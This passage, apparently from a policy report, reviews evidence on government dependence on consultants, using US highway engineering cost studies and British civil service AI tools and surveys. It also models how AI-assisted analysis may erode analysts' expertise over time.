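The type of staff may matter more than the number. The link between managers and consultancy was weaker in trusts with more internal consultants, employees who do similar work to the outside firms. The Bristol team infers that building up such specialists could reduce spending on outside consultants. That is plausible, but a trust might also hire internal consultants because it had already decided to spend less on outside firms.

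### Highway engineers in fifty states

Hospital accounts contain little about the people who buy advice. There is better evidence about buyers in American road building, because state governments hire firms to build and repair most highways. Engineers in each state's department of transportation plan the work, invite bids and supervise the winning firm, so a good engineer is an intelligent customer for roads.

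*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025), the latest version of a study revised several times, reports a survey of 123 state transport officials and 211 contractors about an ordinary job, resurfacing five miles of a two-lane road. Resurfacing rarely provokes lawsuits or local opposition, which are common explanations for the high cost of American infrastructure, so it is a good case for studying the effects of purchasing.

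Most of the officials (88%) and contractors (59%) were worried about understaffing. Most officials (64%) and contractors (78%) also thought that reliance on consultants raised costs. Officials have an interest in saying that their departments need more staff. Contractors have less reason to say so, though some may resent the consultants who inspect their work.

The respondents' comments suggest how consultants might add to costs. One official thought that consultants err on the side of caution in every design because they can't risk a failure. Another wrote that a consultant inspector costs more than an equivalent employee. A contractor complained that outside inspectors ask the builders for their quantities "so they can match your numbers". An inspector who does this hasn't checked the quantities, but the state still pays for the inspection. This is one contractor's complaint, but a department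 without its own inspectors would find this kind of failure the hardest to notice.

Liscow and colleagues then collected the actual costs of 250 resurfacing projects, five from each state. In slides from Brookings (2024), a discussant of an earlier version of the paper called the cost data a "small sample". With so few projects, the staffing estimate is imprecise. One more highway employee per 1,000 residents, or 5,000 more in a state of five million people, was associated with 26% lower costs per mile. The margin of error runs from costs about 44% lower to costs about 6% higher, so the result could be due to chance.

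They also compared costs with 79 of the survey answers. Few of the correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the one between consultants and higher costs did. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024), the earlier version, reports that resurfacing cost almost 20% more per lane-mile where respondents reported consultant costs one standard deviation higher. It also reports that costs were almost 30% higher in states where respondents rated the state's engineers as average than in states where they rated them as moderately good.

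These findings don't show that consultants caused the higher costs, since a shortage of engineers could explain both the costs and the use of consultants. Competition also matters, since each additional bidder was associated with about 8% lower costs.

### What an experienced engineer is worth

California's transport department, Caltrans, can be studied more closely because it records which engineers are responsible for each project. A project head oversees planning, design and bidding, and a construction head supervises the building work. Caltrans pays its 7,000 engineers on a rigid scale, so Liscow and colleagues measured each engineer's quality by how far their pay was above or below the norm for their job title and year. This measure is rough, but engineers with higher scores tended to have more experience.

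Replacing a project head at the 25th percentile of quality with one at the 75th was associated with a 14% lower cost per mile, or $384,000 on the median project. The quality of the construction head made no difference to total costs unless a good project head had planned the job, probably because the plans and contract determine most of the cost before work starts. A state therefore seems to gain more from specifying a road well than from supervising its construction.

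Caltrans told the researchers that it gives its best engineers the harder roads and keeps inexperienced people away from complex projects. If so, the true benefit of a good engineer could be larger than the estimate. Giving the best engineers the easiest roads would have the opposite effect and make them look better than they are.

The best evidence that losing staff raises costs comes from retirements. Pension rules largely determine when engineers retire, so the timing should have little to do with the difficulty of that year's road projects. When an additional 1% of a district's engineers retired, projects awarded that year cost 4.3% more on average and took about 12 days longer. Liscow and colleagues estimate that losing 1% of engineers across California would add $80.2 million to costs and save $14.4 million in pay and benefits.

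A 4.3% rise is surprisingly large for the loss of one engineer in a hundred. The researchers suggest that the engineers who retire would have run the biggest projects. When they simulated this, assuming that less able engineers took over, costs rose by 2.8% to 6.2%. The effect on the median project was smaller and not statistically significant, which also suggests that a few large projects account for much of the rise.

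When an engineer retires, the state loses their knowledge and the remaining engineers have more work. The Californian data can't separate these two effects. Warren (2014), which Liscow and colleagues cite, found that heavier workloads after retirements raised contract costs in the US federal government, so overwork may explain some of the effect in California. If overwork is the main cause, a state could recover fairly quickly by hiring, but if the main cause is lost knowledge, new engineers would need years to become as good as the ones they replaced.

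Low public pay makes either kind of recovery harder. The average Caltrans project head receives $154,000 a year in salary and benefits, while senior engineers in private firms make between $210,000 and $380,000. Liscow and colleagues think that matching private pay for experienced engineers would save more than it cost. *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow 2026) reports that public pay has fallen behind private pay while states have outsourced more of their civil engineering. This pattern is consistent with low pay coming first and outsourcing following.

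### The engineering firms' study

The American Council of Engineering Companies, the engineering firms' association, commissioned a team at New York University to compare the cost of designing roads in-house with the cost of hiring a firm. Griffis (2016), in *Engineering Design Costs*, found that in the 28 states compared, a designer cost the average state transport department $272,684 a year, while a designer at a private firm cost $217,020, including the firm's profit.

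| Average annual figures | State department | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $69,262 | $75,133 |
| Benefits, as a share of salary | 79% | 36% |
| Overheads, as a share of salary | 215% | 125% |
| Total cost | $272,684 | $217,020 |

State designers earned less, so the whole difference comes from benefits and overheads. The overheads depend heavily on assumptions. States don't separate their designers' project time from their other time, so Griffis assumed that projects took up 60% of the total, a figure from surveys of private firms. Overheads also include expenses such as offices and administrative staff. A department that bought all its designs would still need some of these, if only to run the contracts, so it would save less than the comparison suggests.

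Griffis's study doesn't contradict the Californian results, because it measured the cost of designing a project, while Liscow and colleagues measured the cost of the road itself. Griffis reports that design makes up 1% or less of a project's lifetime cost. Hiring a firm would cut the design cost by about 20%, which is at most 0.2% of the lifetime cost. A slightly worse design could easily cancel out that saving.

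Griffis admits that there were "no competent studies" comparing the quality of in-house and outside designs. He argues that firms have better incentives, because a firm that submits a poor design can't expect the same agency to choose it again, and "selection boards have long memories". This incentive only works if the board can recognise a poor design. A board whose experienced engineers have retired may not remember a firm's past work or be able to judge it, and road design would then start to resemble a credence good.

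His argument about workload is stronger. Road budgets rise and fall, and a department that employed enough designers for its busiest year would pay some of them to do very little in a quiet one. A state could reasonably keep a stable group of good project managers and buy extra design work when it needs it. The Californian data are consistent with that arrangement, since the savings there came from the person in charge of the project.

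### Cost, dependence and judgement

The studies differ in what they measured and in how far they can separate cause from correlation.

| Evidence | What it measures | Case for a causal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy and colleagues: repeat spending | Dependence | Weak, because lasting need would look the same |
| Sturdy and colleagues: efficiency | Cost | Moderate, because past inefficiency didn't predict spending |
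| University of Bristol: number of managers | Dependence | Weak |
| Liscow and colleagues: fifty states | Cost | Weak |
| Liscow and colleagues: Californian retirements | Cost | Fairly strong, though workload may explain part of it |
| Griffis: price of a designer | Cost | None, because it compares accounts |

No study in the table measured officials' ability to judge advice or tracked a department's skills before and after it began to rely on consultants. The claim that reliance reduces skill therefore still depends on case histories and the general idea of learning by doing. The Californian retirements show that losing experienced people is costly, but not that hiring consultants makes a government lose them.

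Studies of government purchasing come a little closer to measuring judgement. Liscow and colleagues cite Best and colleagues (2023), who found that differences between individual officials and between their organisations explained nearly 40% of the variation in the prices Russian public bodies paid for goods. They also cite Decarolis and colleagues (2020), who linked more competent US federal agencies to fewer delays and lower costs. Who does the buying clearly matters when researchers can compare prices. It probably matters for policy advice too, but advice is a credence good, so a buyer's mistakes are much harder to observe.

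A highway project in Boston illustrates how a client can fail to judge a design. Massachusetts has spent 13 years planning to replace an elevated section in the Allston district, with the engineering firm VHB doing much of the design. In *Outsourcing the Drawing Board*, Miller blames the delay on the state's reliance on consultants. He isn't neutral, because he was running for the state legislature on a promise to hire more in-house staff, but the events he describes are informative.

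In 2019 the state's transport department proposed a "temporary" four-lane road over the Charles River to carry traffic during construction. It withdrew the plan after the state's environmental permitting agency strongly opposed it. Someone who knew the agency well might have anticipated this opposition. A local group called A Better City, which had hired its own engineers, proposed putting the motorway at ground level instead. The department agreed to evaluate that design in 2020 and made it the preferred option in 2021.

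Miller points out that VHB also worked on nine of Boston's ten largest active development projects in 2024, most of which were going ahead. He thinks private developers may have been better at pursuing their own interests than an understaffed public agency. They also had fewer parties to satisfy than a department rebuilding a motorway beside a river. Staff numbers only partly fit his account, because the department was hiring civil engineers quickly when VHB started work in 2014 and only began to lose them in 2016. The department also recognised the better design once it had a rival proposal to compare with its own.

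## How governments use AI for policy work, and how it differs from hiring consultants

In Boston, the transport department recognised a better design only after a local group had hired engineers to produce one. An official with an AI system can get a rival policy proposal in a few minutes at almost no cost. This could help officials judge the advice they buy, or it could make them dependent on AI. The outcome depends largely on what officials use AI for, and ministers have announced many more uses than anyone has documented.

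### What British officials use AI for

In early 2025 the British government announced a set of AI tools called Humphrey. Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive* describes three for policy work. Consult analyses the public's responses to government consultations in hours rather than months. Parlex searches parliamentary debates to help officials manage bills, and Redbox summarises policy and helps prepare briefings.

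Officials choose the policy, but these tools can affect the choice because they select what officials read. For example, 3,000 people might respond to a plan for a bus lane, and one of them might be a paramedic who explains that ambulances need the road. Officials could miss her response if the tool doesn't select it.

The Cabinet Office tested Redbox, an AI chatbot for civil servants. During the trial, Computing's *Cabinet Office trials AI chatbot for civil service* reported that every civil servant would eventually have access, but Redbox never reached them all. Staff used it for summaries, redrafts and translations, according to *DSIT - Redbox*, an official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The central team retired it in December 2025.

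The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, now called DBT Assist, which two of its staff describe in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). It offers tools for particular tasks instead of a blank chat window. One checks the argument and evidence in submissions, the papers on which ministers base decisions. Another extracts information about companies from internal databases, and the team is building a third to help plan trade negotiations.

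The same department has published an unusually detailed record of what officials do with AI. From October to December 2024 it gave 1,000 staff M365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs. For one week they kept a diary of each use. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counts 1,424 uses in 16 categories, including these:

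| Task | Uses recorded | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 16% |
| Writing an email | 167 | 12% |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 153 | 11% |
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 8% |
| Data analysis | 48 | 3% |
| Summarising research | 45 | 3% |

About one in seven uses of Copilot was for drafting a briefing, analysing data or summarising research, the work closest to policy advice. This may overstate how much the department relied on Copilot, since 82% of the 300 people who returned usable diaries had volunteered for the pilot. Across all licence holders, the average was little more than one action per working day.

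Most respondents (72%) were satisfied with Copilot. But the department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without a licence hadn't noticed any improvement. It also found that users checked Copilot's output inconsistently.

The Department for Business and Trade was also evaluating Redbox, according to its *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025). The Government Digital Service ran a larger Copilot trial across departments, with about 20,000 people. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* measured time saved, job satisfaction and quality of work. An employer would reasonably want to know these things, but these measures don't show whether staff could still do the work without the tool.

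Almost 344,000 people answered the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which included questions about AI for the first time (Dunton, *People Survey 2025*, 2026). In the median organisation, 27% of staff thought that AI saved them at least an hour a week, or just under 3% of a 37-hour week. The median gives a small agency the same weight as the tax authority, so 27% isn't the share of all civil servants. The figure was 57% in the science and technology department and 22% in both the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. The Cabinet Office also found that 76% expected AI to change how they do their job within five years, but it didn't ask what people used AI for.

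*Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports an August and September 2025 survey of 2,067 members of the FDA, a trade union for managers and professionals in public service. It found that 63% had used AI themselves. Among those who had come across AI at work, 75% mentioned its use for processing documents, 65% for meetings and 25% for technical or analytical work. Nine-tenths cited only what the researchers call "basic, personal use". Only 18% of all respondents had introduced an AI tool that their colleagues then adopted.

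The union supported this research, and its members aren't a random sample of officials, but their answers resemble the diary entries. In 2024 and 2025, most British officials who used AI seem to have used it to do clerical work quickly rather than to get advice. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so analysis may now make up a larger share of officials' requests.

### AI in the 2025 Spending Review

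The Treasury seems to have gone further than most departments. In *Treasury aiming to reduce micromanagement of departments*, Markson quotes Russell, a senior Treasury official, who said that the department had its own chatbot, HMT GPT, and was testing Copilot with a quarter of its staff. It was also studying how AI could help its policy teams at every stage, from researching an issue to writing the advice.

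In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that the British Treasury used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which set their budgets for several years. He concludes that foreign software now "helps decide" how much Britain spends on housing, schools and hospitals. Dunn interviewed dozens of people, most of whom asked not to be named, but he doesn't give a source for the claim about bids.

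In *Treasury*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2025, Murray (2025) mentioned HMT GPT among the Treasury's tools for policy makers and said the department was adopting "this modern, digital approach" for the review. Darren Jones, the minister in charge, later told Sky News in an interview republished by Newsio that HMT GPT "helps us pull together all the information across government" to make better decisions.

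*Let's play cost-cutting* (Grice, 2025) described a different "AI tool", which let cabinet ministers raise and lower budgets and flashed red when their choices broke the government's borrowing rules. Jones had called it a "dashboard" in a Financial Times interview, which Today in the Markets republished. A spreadsheet could add up budgets and calculate the tax rise needed to cover any excess, so this tool is poor evidence that AI analysed anything.

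There is also some reason to doubt that the Treasury had a specialised system for judging bids. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the Spending Review*, published the same month as the review, proposed AI advice on the strength of bids as something to develop over time. In another written answer, *Treasury*, from September 2025, Reynolds (2025) listed two secure language models and a tool that retrieves information from documents, and said the Treasury tells staff that these tools aren't there to replace colleagues in making decisions.

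Officials most likely used general tools to summarise and compare bids. Whether this gave AI any influence depends on whether they also read the bids themselves. Suppose a bid for prison repairs mentions on page 63 that a wing will close without the money, and the AI's summary leaves this out. An official who reads only the summary will negotiate as if the wing would stay open, even though nobody asked the AI for a recommendation. If she also reads the bid, the summary only saves her time. Dunn's conclusion would need evidence that officials often relied on the summaries alone.

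Dunn also claims that an act of parliament already contains text written by a language model. His source was one of a group of officials who introduce AI into government, and he doesn't name the act. The claim is plausible, but it would be true whether the model tidied up a definition or drafted a new criminal offence.

### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand's government asked its staff about AI use more directly than Britain's did. According to the Public Service Commission, 33% of public servants who took part in its 2025 census had used AI for work, and 14% used it regularly.

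In the United States, the best-documented issue is dependence on suppliers. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) trace how far Anthropic's model, Claude, has spread through the federal government. Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that agencies already use. Their essay followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a "supply chain" risk.

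The dispute was about military uses, so it is little evidence of how American officials prepare policy advice. But it shows that an agency may depend on an AI company it has no contract with, because the company's model is inside another supplier's product.

### How an AI adviser differs from a consultancy

Price is the most obvious difference. Civil Service World reports that departments have been paying consultants about £100,000 each time for help analysing consultation responses. Once a department has an AI tool, one more question costs it very little. This removes a crude check on demand, because an official who wants a £100,000 study has to persuade somebody to pay for it, but can usually question a chatbot without approval. A department could therefore use more outside analysis while spending less on consultants, and auditors who looked only at spending would miss the increase.

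AI is also much faster. The minister with the care voucher had until Friday to find out what would happen if the 1% was wrong. An AI system could have repeated the sum for 2%, 4% and 6% on Wednesday afternoon, and suggested places where support had fallen before. Checking the answers doesn't get faster in the same way. James Ancell, head of foresight at the Cabinet Office's data and analysis centre, writes in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* that even if analysts can produce papers in seconds, the people who use them won't have more time to read.

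Consultants usually work on a project with a contract and start and end dates. An AI assistant is available in the programs officials use to write emails, take minutes and draft briefings, so it can contribute to every stage of a policy without anyone deciding that it should. Canada's auditors could list all 97 of McKinsey's federal contracts and examine the files. An auditor studying how AI had affected a pension reform would have to search months of chats, meeting summaries and drafts by a dozen officials, assuming the department had kept them.

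AI has one advantage over consultants in keeping government information confidential. The PwC partner who advised the Australian Treasury shared what he learned with colleagues, who used it to win clients. The Department for Business and Trade states that M365 Copilot isn't trained on what its users type in, which would prevent the model from revealing that information to other clients. But Copilot can draw on any work document its user has permission to open, which is far more than most consultants see. The department also has to trust the supplier to keep the data as it promised.

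When a consultancy's contract ends, the consultants leave with what they learned. With AI, what a department keeps depends partly on who built the tool. The Department for Business and Trade could keep Redbox going after the central team retired it because the department's staff had the code and two years' experience of adapting it. But a department that owns its tool usually rents the model it runs on, and Dunn points out that these models come from the United States and China.

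A department can also be left with a tool that nobody there understands. Ancell has used AI to build models of tax and spending choices, often in less than a day, and he says he doesn't always fully grasp the code. If he changed jobs, his successor would inherit the models and understand them even less.

Consultants are easier to hold to account than AI models. French senators questioned witnesses about consultancies under oath, and PwC had to give up its Australian government business. Parliament can't question a model, and its developer may be unable to explain a particular answer. In practice, responsibility falls on the official. When officials use an AI-generated summary in a submission to a minister, as Dennen and Chernbumroong put it, "their name is on it". Responsibility is clearer than it was in France, where consultants wrote notes on the health ministry's letterhead, but this protects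 the minister only if the official has checked the summary.

This difference also limits how much consulting work AI can replace, because a chatbot's endorsement of a decision carries little weight. A tax chief who told an angry parliament that a chatbot had recommended closing thirty local offices would probably make matters worse.

### The same advice in every department

Jonathan Aberman, who runs a company called Hupside, argues in a Federal News Network commentary that AI trains government staff to think alike. He thinks language models pull memos and policy options towards a "statistical center", so agencies that all use them will produce similar proposals and miss what the models miss. He offers no measurements to support this.

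Suppose five departments each need to know how quickly heat pumps will become cheaper, and any adviser has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If each department asks a different adviser, and the advisers' errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five are. When one is wrong, the Treasury will usually see that the estimates disagree and ask why. If all five departments get the same answer from the same model, the average number of wrong estimates stays the same, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to 10%, and the Treasury will see no disagreement that could alert it to the error.

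Suppliers' use of the same AI model matters most when a minister wants a second opinion. The rulers Weber described set experts against one another because they couldn't judge the experts' claims themselves. A minister might try to do the same by asking three suppliers for analysis. But if all three suppliers' products run on Claude, as some of those that Goodwin and Salem list do, she may get the same opinion from each.

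Consultants can also share methods and make the same mistakes, and McKinsey alone advised several parts of the French government. A model's answers vary with the question and the documents an official supplies, and departments can use different models, as the Treasury does. Sometimes a government wants uniformity, since budgets are hard to compare if each department uses its own inflation forecast. Uniform advice is still a real risk, but a government can reduce it fairly easily if it knows which model each product uses.

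### Bringing work back in-house

Optimists expect AI to let officials take back work they now send to consultants. The clearest example is Consult, a civil service tool for analysing consultation responses, which the government presents as an alternative to paying a firm £100,000. Officials who run the tool themselves can ask a further question the next morning and read the original responses when a result looks odd. Consult passed its first public test in 2025 (Dunton, *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*).

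DBT Assist might also improve checking. A policy adviser told the team that its Submissions Checker acts as "an independent pair of eyes" and helps stop ministers' offices sending papers back for correction. The tool does part of the job that the British guidance gives to the assurer, which nobody was doing for the care voucher. But one satisfied user is weak evidence, and a clearly argued paper can still leave out residential care.

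There is no good evidence yet that AI has cut consultancy bills. Britain's clampdown on consultancy spending began in July 2024, before the government announced Humphrey, so the early savings can't be credited to AI. Jones (2025) said in a July 2025 written answer, *Public Sector*, that the Treasury had made no central assessment of the costs and savings of adopting AI. Adopting AI can evidently create a need for outside advice too. The Treasury has since asked a private-sector group to advise departments on using AI more widely, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*.

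Bringing work back in-house also requires staff. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, sent to a parliamentary committee in May 2026, Mian (2026) said the government would have to act collectively, with the help of Treasury and Cabinet Office controls, to replace temporary outside workers with "sustainable in-house capability". As one step, he suggested exempting early-career programmes from headcount limits. Britain removed its overall cap on civil service numbers in 2024, but such limits clearly still matter.

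### A second wave of outsourcing

Goodwin and Salem expect AI to continue the shift that outsourcing began. Outsourcing replaced public employees with private ones, and AI, they argue, replaces both with privately developed systems. On this view, a department that swaps its consultants for an AI model hasn't recovered any in-house expertise, because the analysis still happens outside government and fewer people anywhere know how to do it.

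Outsourcing policy work to AI may be more serious than outsourcing it to contractors, for three reasons. AI can carry out a whole process, whereas a contractor usually handled a defined part of it. Governments buy AI as general "intelligence", which makes it easy to hand over one more decision. Policy also starts to depend on how an agency configures its AI, which the agency settles in a purchasing contract. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite public comment, but they face much weaker openness requirements when they buy software.

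The third reason is the most original and applies well beyond the military. For example, a benefits agency might instruct an AI system to flag every claim with a missing document as high risk. If officials then investigate every flagged claim, the instruction works much like a regulation, though nobody outside the agency has had a chance to object. The argument about replacing staff is weaker, because Goodwin and Salem rely mainly on the Anthropic dispute and don't show that any agency has replaced its policy analysts with AI.

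Governments have said they want fewer staff. Russell told members of parliament that AI could help the Treasury provide "the same quality of policy advice with a slightly smaller workforce". Britain's chancellor has promised to cut running costs by 15% by the end of the decade. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said civil service numbers would "almost certainly" fall as government adopts AI, according to Computing's *AI and technology tasked with cutting civil service costs by 15%*. The Department for Business and Trade has begun what Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) calls an "AI-enabled" restructure. The article criticises it as change by stealth, but the label isn't proof that AI now does the work of any post the department removes. Aberman writes that US agencies have lost many staff, and that those who remain must do more work with AI's help, which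 tempts them to accept whatever it produces.

*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) offers some evidence for a milder outcome. It examines American federal agencies from 2019 to 2024, using scores for how far AI could in principle affect each occupation. As agencies' staff shifted towards occupations with higher scores, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs rose. The paper describes this as reallocation rather than displacement.

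But the study didn't measure whether agencies used AI. Because each occupation's score is fixed, an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of staff changes. An agency that replaces ten warehouse workers with ten economists scores as more exposed to AI and less routine at the same time, even if it has never bought an AI system. The study also ends before the 2025 staff cuts.

The same department could end up with either the optimistic or the pessimistic outcome. Suppose it runs eight consultations a year, pays consultants £800,000 to analyse the responses, and employs two junior analysts at £60,000 each to manage the contracts. With Consult, it could end the contracts and have the analysts run the tool and read a sample of the responses themselves, so they would work more directly with the evidence than before. Alternatively, it could end the contracts, cut the analysts' posts as well,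 and leave a senior official to read the tool's summary. That would save a further £120,000, but nobody would learn the work.

Ending the contracts provides 87% of the total saving, before the cost of the tool, so a department that cared only about money could keep the two analysts and lose little. But only removing the analysts would help it meet a target for cutting staff, because consultants don't count towards civil service headcount.

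## How analysts lose skill, or never gain it, when AI does the analysis

A department that keeps its junior analysts after buying an AI tool may still lose its analytical skill, depending on what work the analysts continue to do themselves.

AI could deskill a department in two ways. Suppose a transport ministry employs Ruth, who has forecast rail passenger numbers for fifteen years, and Daniel, who joined last month and can't yet forecast. If an AI system now produces the forecasts, Ruth may gradually forget how to build one, or lose the habit of noticing when a figure looks wrong, and Daniel may never learn to forecast.

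Ruth's loss is probably easier to reverse. She could practise again, and she still remembers the year when a new timetable made the forecast useless. Daniel would have to start from the beginning, and he would need someone like Ruth to teach him. His lack of skill is also harder to notice, because nobody expects a new recruit to be good at forecasting.

### The Institute for Government's paradox

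*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes how AI makes subject knowledge both more necessary and harder to acquire for officials in Daniel's position. Officials need that knowledge to catch AI's mistakes and to add knowledge it lacks. It is harder to acquire because officials have usually begun to learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which AI is especially good at.

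A new official might once have spent two weeks reading about rail fares to write a four-page briefing. Along the way, she would also have learned which studies were weak, which experts disagreed and which questions nobody had answered. An AI system can now write the briefing in a few minutes. The minister gets much the same briefing, but the official learns only what is in it.

The Institute for Government hopes officials will use the time AI saves them to learn things nobody has written down, such as how hospital staff get round a target. This is reasonable, but the Institute recognises that officials need some basic expertise before visiting a hospital is much use. An official who doesn't know how hospitals receive their money won't know what to ask the finance director, or whether to believe the answer.

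The Institute drafted its paper while companies were releasing early "reasoning" models, and it expected some of AI's shortcomings to be temporary. As AI makes fewer mistakes, officials less often need the knowledge to catch them, but they also have less reason to do the work themselves, so they learn less. If AI becomes very reliable on most questions but occasionally goes badly wrong, a department could need an expert only twice a year and have no way to train one.

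Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* adds that today's experts direct AI well because they spent their careers developing judgement without it. If so, early trials may be too encouraging. If a ministry gives AI to Ruth, who spent fifteen years forecasting by hand, and measures excellent results, it still doesn't know how AI will perform with Daniel in 2040.

### Why a manager might accept the loss

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a sensible manager might not limit her staff's use of AI, even if she could predict exactly how much skill they would lose.

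They divide the benefit of an AI tool into two parts. One part is the same for every user. An AI system can summarise forty evaluations of a housing subsidy equally well for Ruth and for Daniel. The other part grows with the user's skill. If the system suggests six reasons why rents have risen, the list is worth more to someone who can tell which two are plausible. A worker's output is then

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

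where *S* is the worker's skill and *u* is how heavily she uses AI, from 0 (never) to 1 (for everything). The first term is the work she does herself. In the second term, *α* is the benefit that doesn't depend on skill, *βS* is the benefit that does, and *γu* reduces the return as she delegates more.

Skill changes each year by

*κ*[*S*₀(1 − *u*) − *S*]

where *S*₀ is the level she would reach by doing everything unaided, and *κ* is the speed at which she learns and forgets. Her skill therefore drifts towards *S*₀(1 − *u*). If she delegates a quarter of her practice, she eventually has three-quarters of the skill she could have had.

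The manager chooses *u*, the level of AI use. Output rises as soon as staff start using AI, while skill declines over several years, so her choice depends on how much she cares about later years. In one of Caosun and Aral's numerical examples, a manager who expects to stay for about three years sets *u* at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential when *u* is 0.26 and 86% when it is 0.14.

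In this example, output rises before it falls, which explains the manager's choice. If *γ* is 1, as in several of the paper's figures, the equations imply that a fully skilled worker's output rises by about 24% when she starts using AI. After three years it is still about 5% above its old level. It falls below that level shortly before the fifth year and settles about 6% lower. A manager who leaves after three years sees output above its old level throughout, and the loss comes under her successor.

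Short-sighted managers are only part of the explanation. The worker who chose for herself would also end up about 1% less productive than before, because she would accept a small permanent loss in return for several good years. Warning people about deskilling may therefore change very little if they already expect it and think the good years are worth it.

In government, the person who decides to use AI could be even less likely to bear the consequences. A director who introduces AI in a pensions team may have moved to another department by the time a minister needs someone who understands pensions. Caosun and Aral also assume that everybody can observe output. But policy advice is a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after it has been used. The director may see only that her team writes more papers, and the fall in their quality could go unnoticed for much longer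 than five years.

In the model, when the benefit of AI depends strongly on skill (*β* above 1), skilled workers use it more, but they use it less if they lose skill, so the process corrects itself. When the benefit depends little on skill (*β* below 1), the least skilled workers use AI most, lose more skill and then use it even more. In one example, where expertise takes about a decade to build, workers who start below a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, and those who start above that level reach their full potential. A manager who plans further ahead can lower that threshold. If the model is right, the same tool could leave Ruth unharmed and stop Daniel from ever becoming a forecaster.

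Caosun and Aral's result depends on their assumption that using AI always reduces the skill a worker builds. They acknowledge that this excludes tools that teach, and new skills workers might gain in place of old ones. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimated from a real workplace. The model explains well why an organisation might knowingly accept deskilling, but it can't show that deskilling happens.

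### Juniors who don't become seniors

Caosun and Aral model one worker at a time, but a department needs a steady supply of new experts. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper, extends their model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Most of its staffing parameters are assumptions.

Catrinescu orders a firm's tasks by how much of the knowledge each one requires is written down. Juniors do the tasks that written knowledge covers, and seniors do those that need judgement. AI companies gradually extend their tools to more of the tasks that need judgement. Juniors become seniors only through unaided practice on work the tools don't yet cover. They get less of that practice as they delegate more and as the tools improve.

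In the paper's main scenario, the firm produces new seniors at only 36% of its old rate by 2035. It doesn't notice at first because it still has the seniors it trained earlier, but it runs short of them in 2032. The shortage reduces its output by 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Nearly all of the fall in new seniors by 2035 comes from juniors delegating their work to AI. If juniors used no AI, the firm would still produce new seniors at 98% of the old rate.

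The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The rate in 2035 is 52% of its old level if Catrinescu sets the benefit of AI to match early workplace experiments, and zero with more autonomous tools. In the model, firms also employ 7 to 14% fewer seniors by mid-2026 than in 2022, but American payroll data show senior employment flat or rising in the same occupations. Catrinescu attributes the gap to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they don't strictly need. The forecast's dates therefore deserve little confidence, though it is plausible that a firm would stop producing experts some time before it ran short of them.

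Part of the model applies well to government. Catrinescu distinguishes between judgement common to many firms, which AI companies can learn from other customers, and knowledge that belongs to one firm, such as why it took a decision in 2019. No outside supplier can provide the second kind. The same problem affects the department that once dropped a care voucher because no firm would serve remote villages. An AI adviser can take that reason into account only if somebody recorded it and gives the adviser the file.

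### An invented example: a unit of twenty senior analysts

The delay is easier to see with simple numbers. The following unit is invented, and so are all its figures.

A policy unit has 20 senior analysts. Each year 10% of them leave, which is two people at first. When juniors do all their work unaided, two of them become senior each year, so the unit stays at 20. It then gives its juniors an AI system, and the share of work they do unaided drops to 30%. If the supply of new seniors falls in proportion, the unit gains 0.6 a year, or three every five years. The number of seniors after *t* years is

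6 + 14 × 0.9*ᵗ*

which gives about 14 after five years, 11 after ten, and 6 in the long run, when the 0.6 who leave each year match the 0.6 who arrive.

The unit's output may not fall during this time. If it wrote 100 papers a year before, it could write 100 or 150 with AI and fewer senior analysts. A director who only counted papers would see no problem after ten years, even though the unit had lost nearly half of its experts.

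The result in this example depends most on the assumption that juniors learn nothing from AI-assisted work. The table shows how the result changes if they learn something.

| What juniors learn from AI-assisted work | Seniors after 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Half as much as from unaided work | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| As much as from unaided work | 20 | 20 | 20 |

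The unit could also recruit experts from elsewhere. In the worst case, it would need to hire about seven every five years to stay at 20. That is feasible if other organisations are still training experts, but much harder if every employer has stopped training them too.

Recovery would be slow. If the unit went back to fully unaided work after ten years of the worst case, and two juniors became senior every year again, it would have only about 17 seniors a decade later. This assumes that 11 seniors can teach as well as 20 could, and that the unit still has juniors to teach.

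### When the paper no longer shows that its author understands it

Directors have usually judged analysts by their work. A good paper on pension ages was fairly strong evidence that its author understood the subject, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that AI weakens this connection. An organisation still receives the policy memo, but the memo no longer shows that anybody there understood the alternatives. A department could therefore keep promoting an analyst for ten years based on papers the analyst can't explain.

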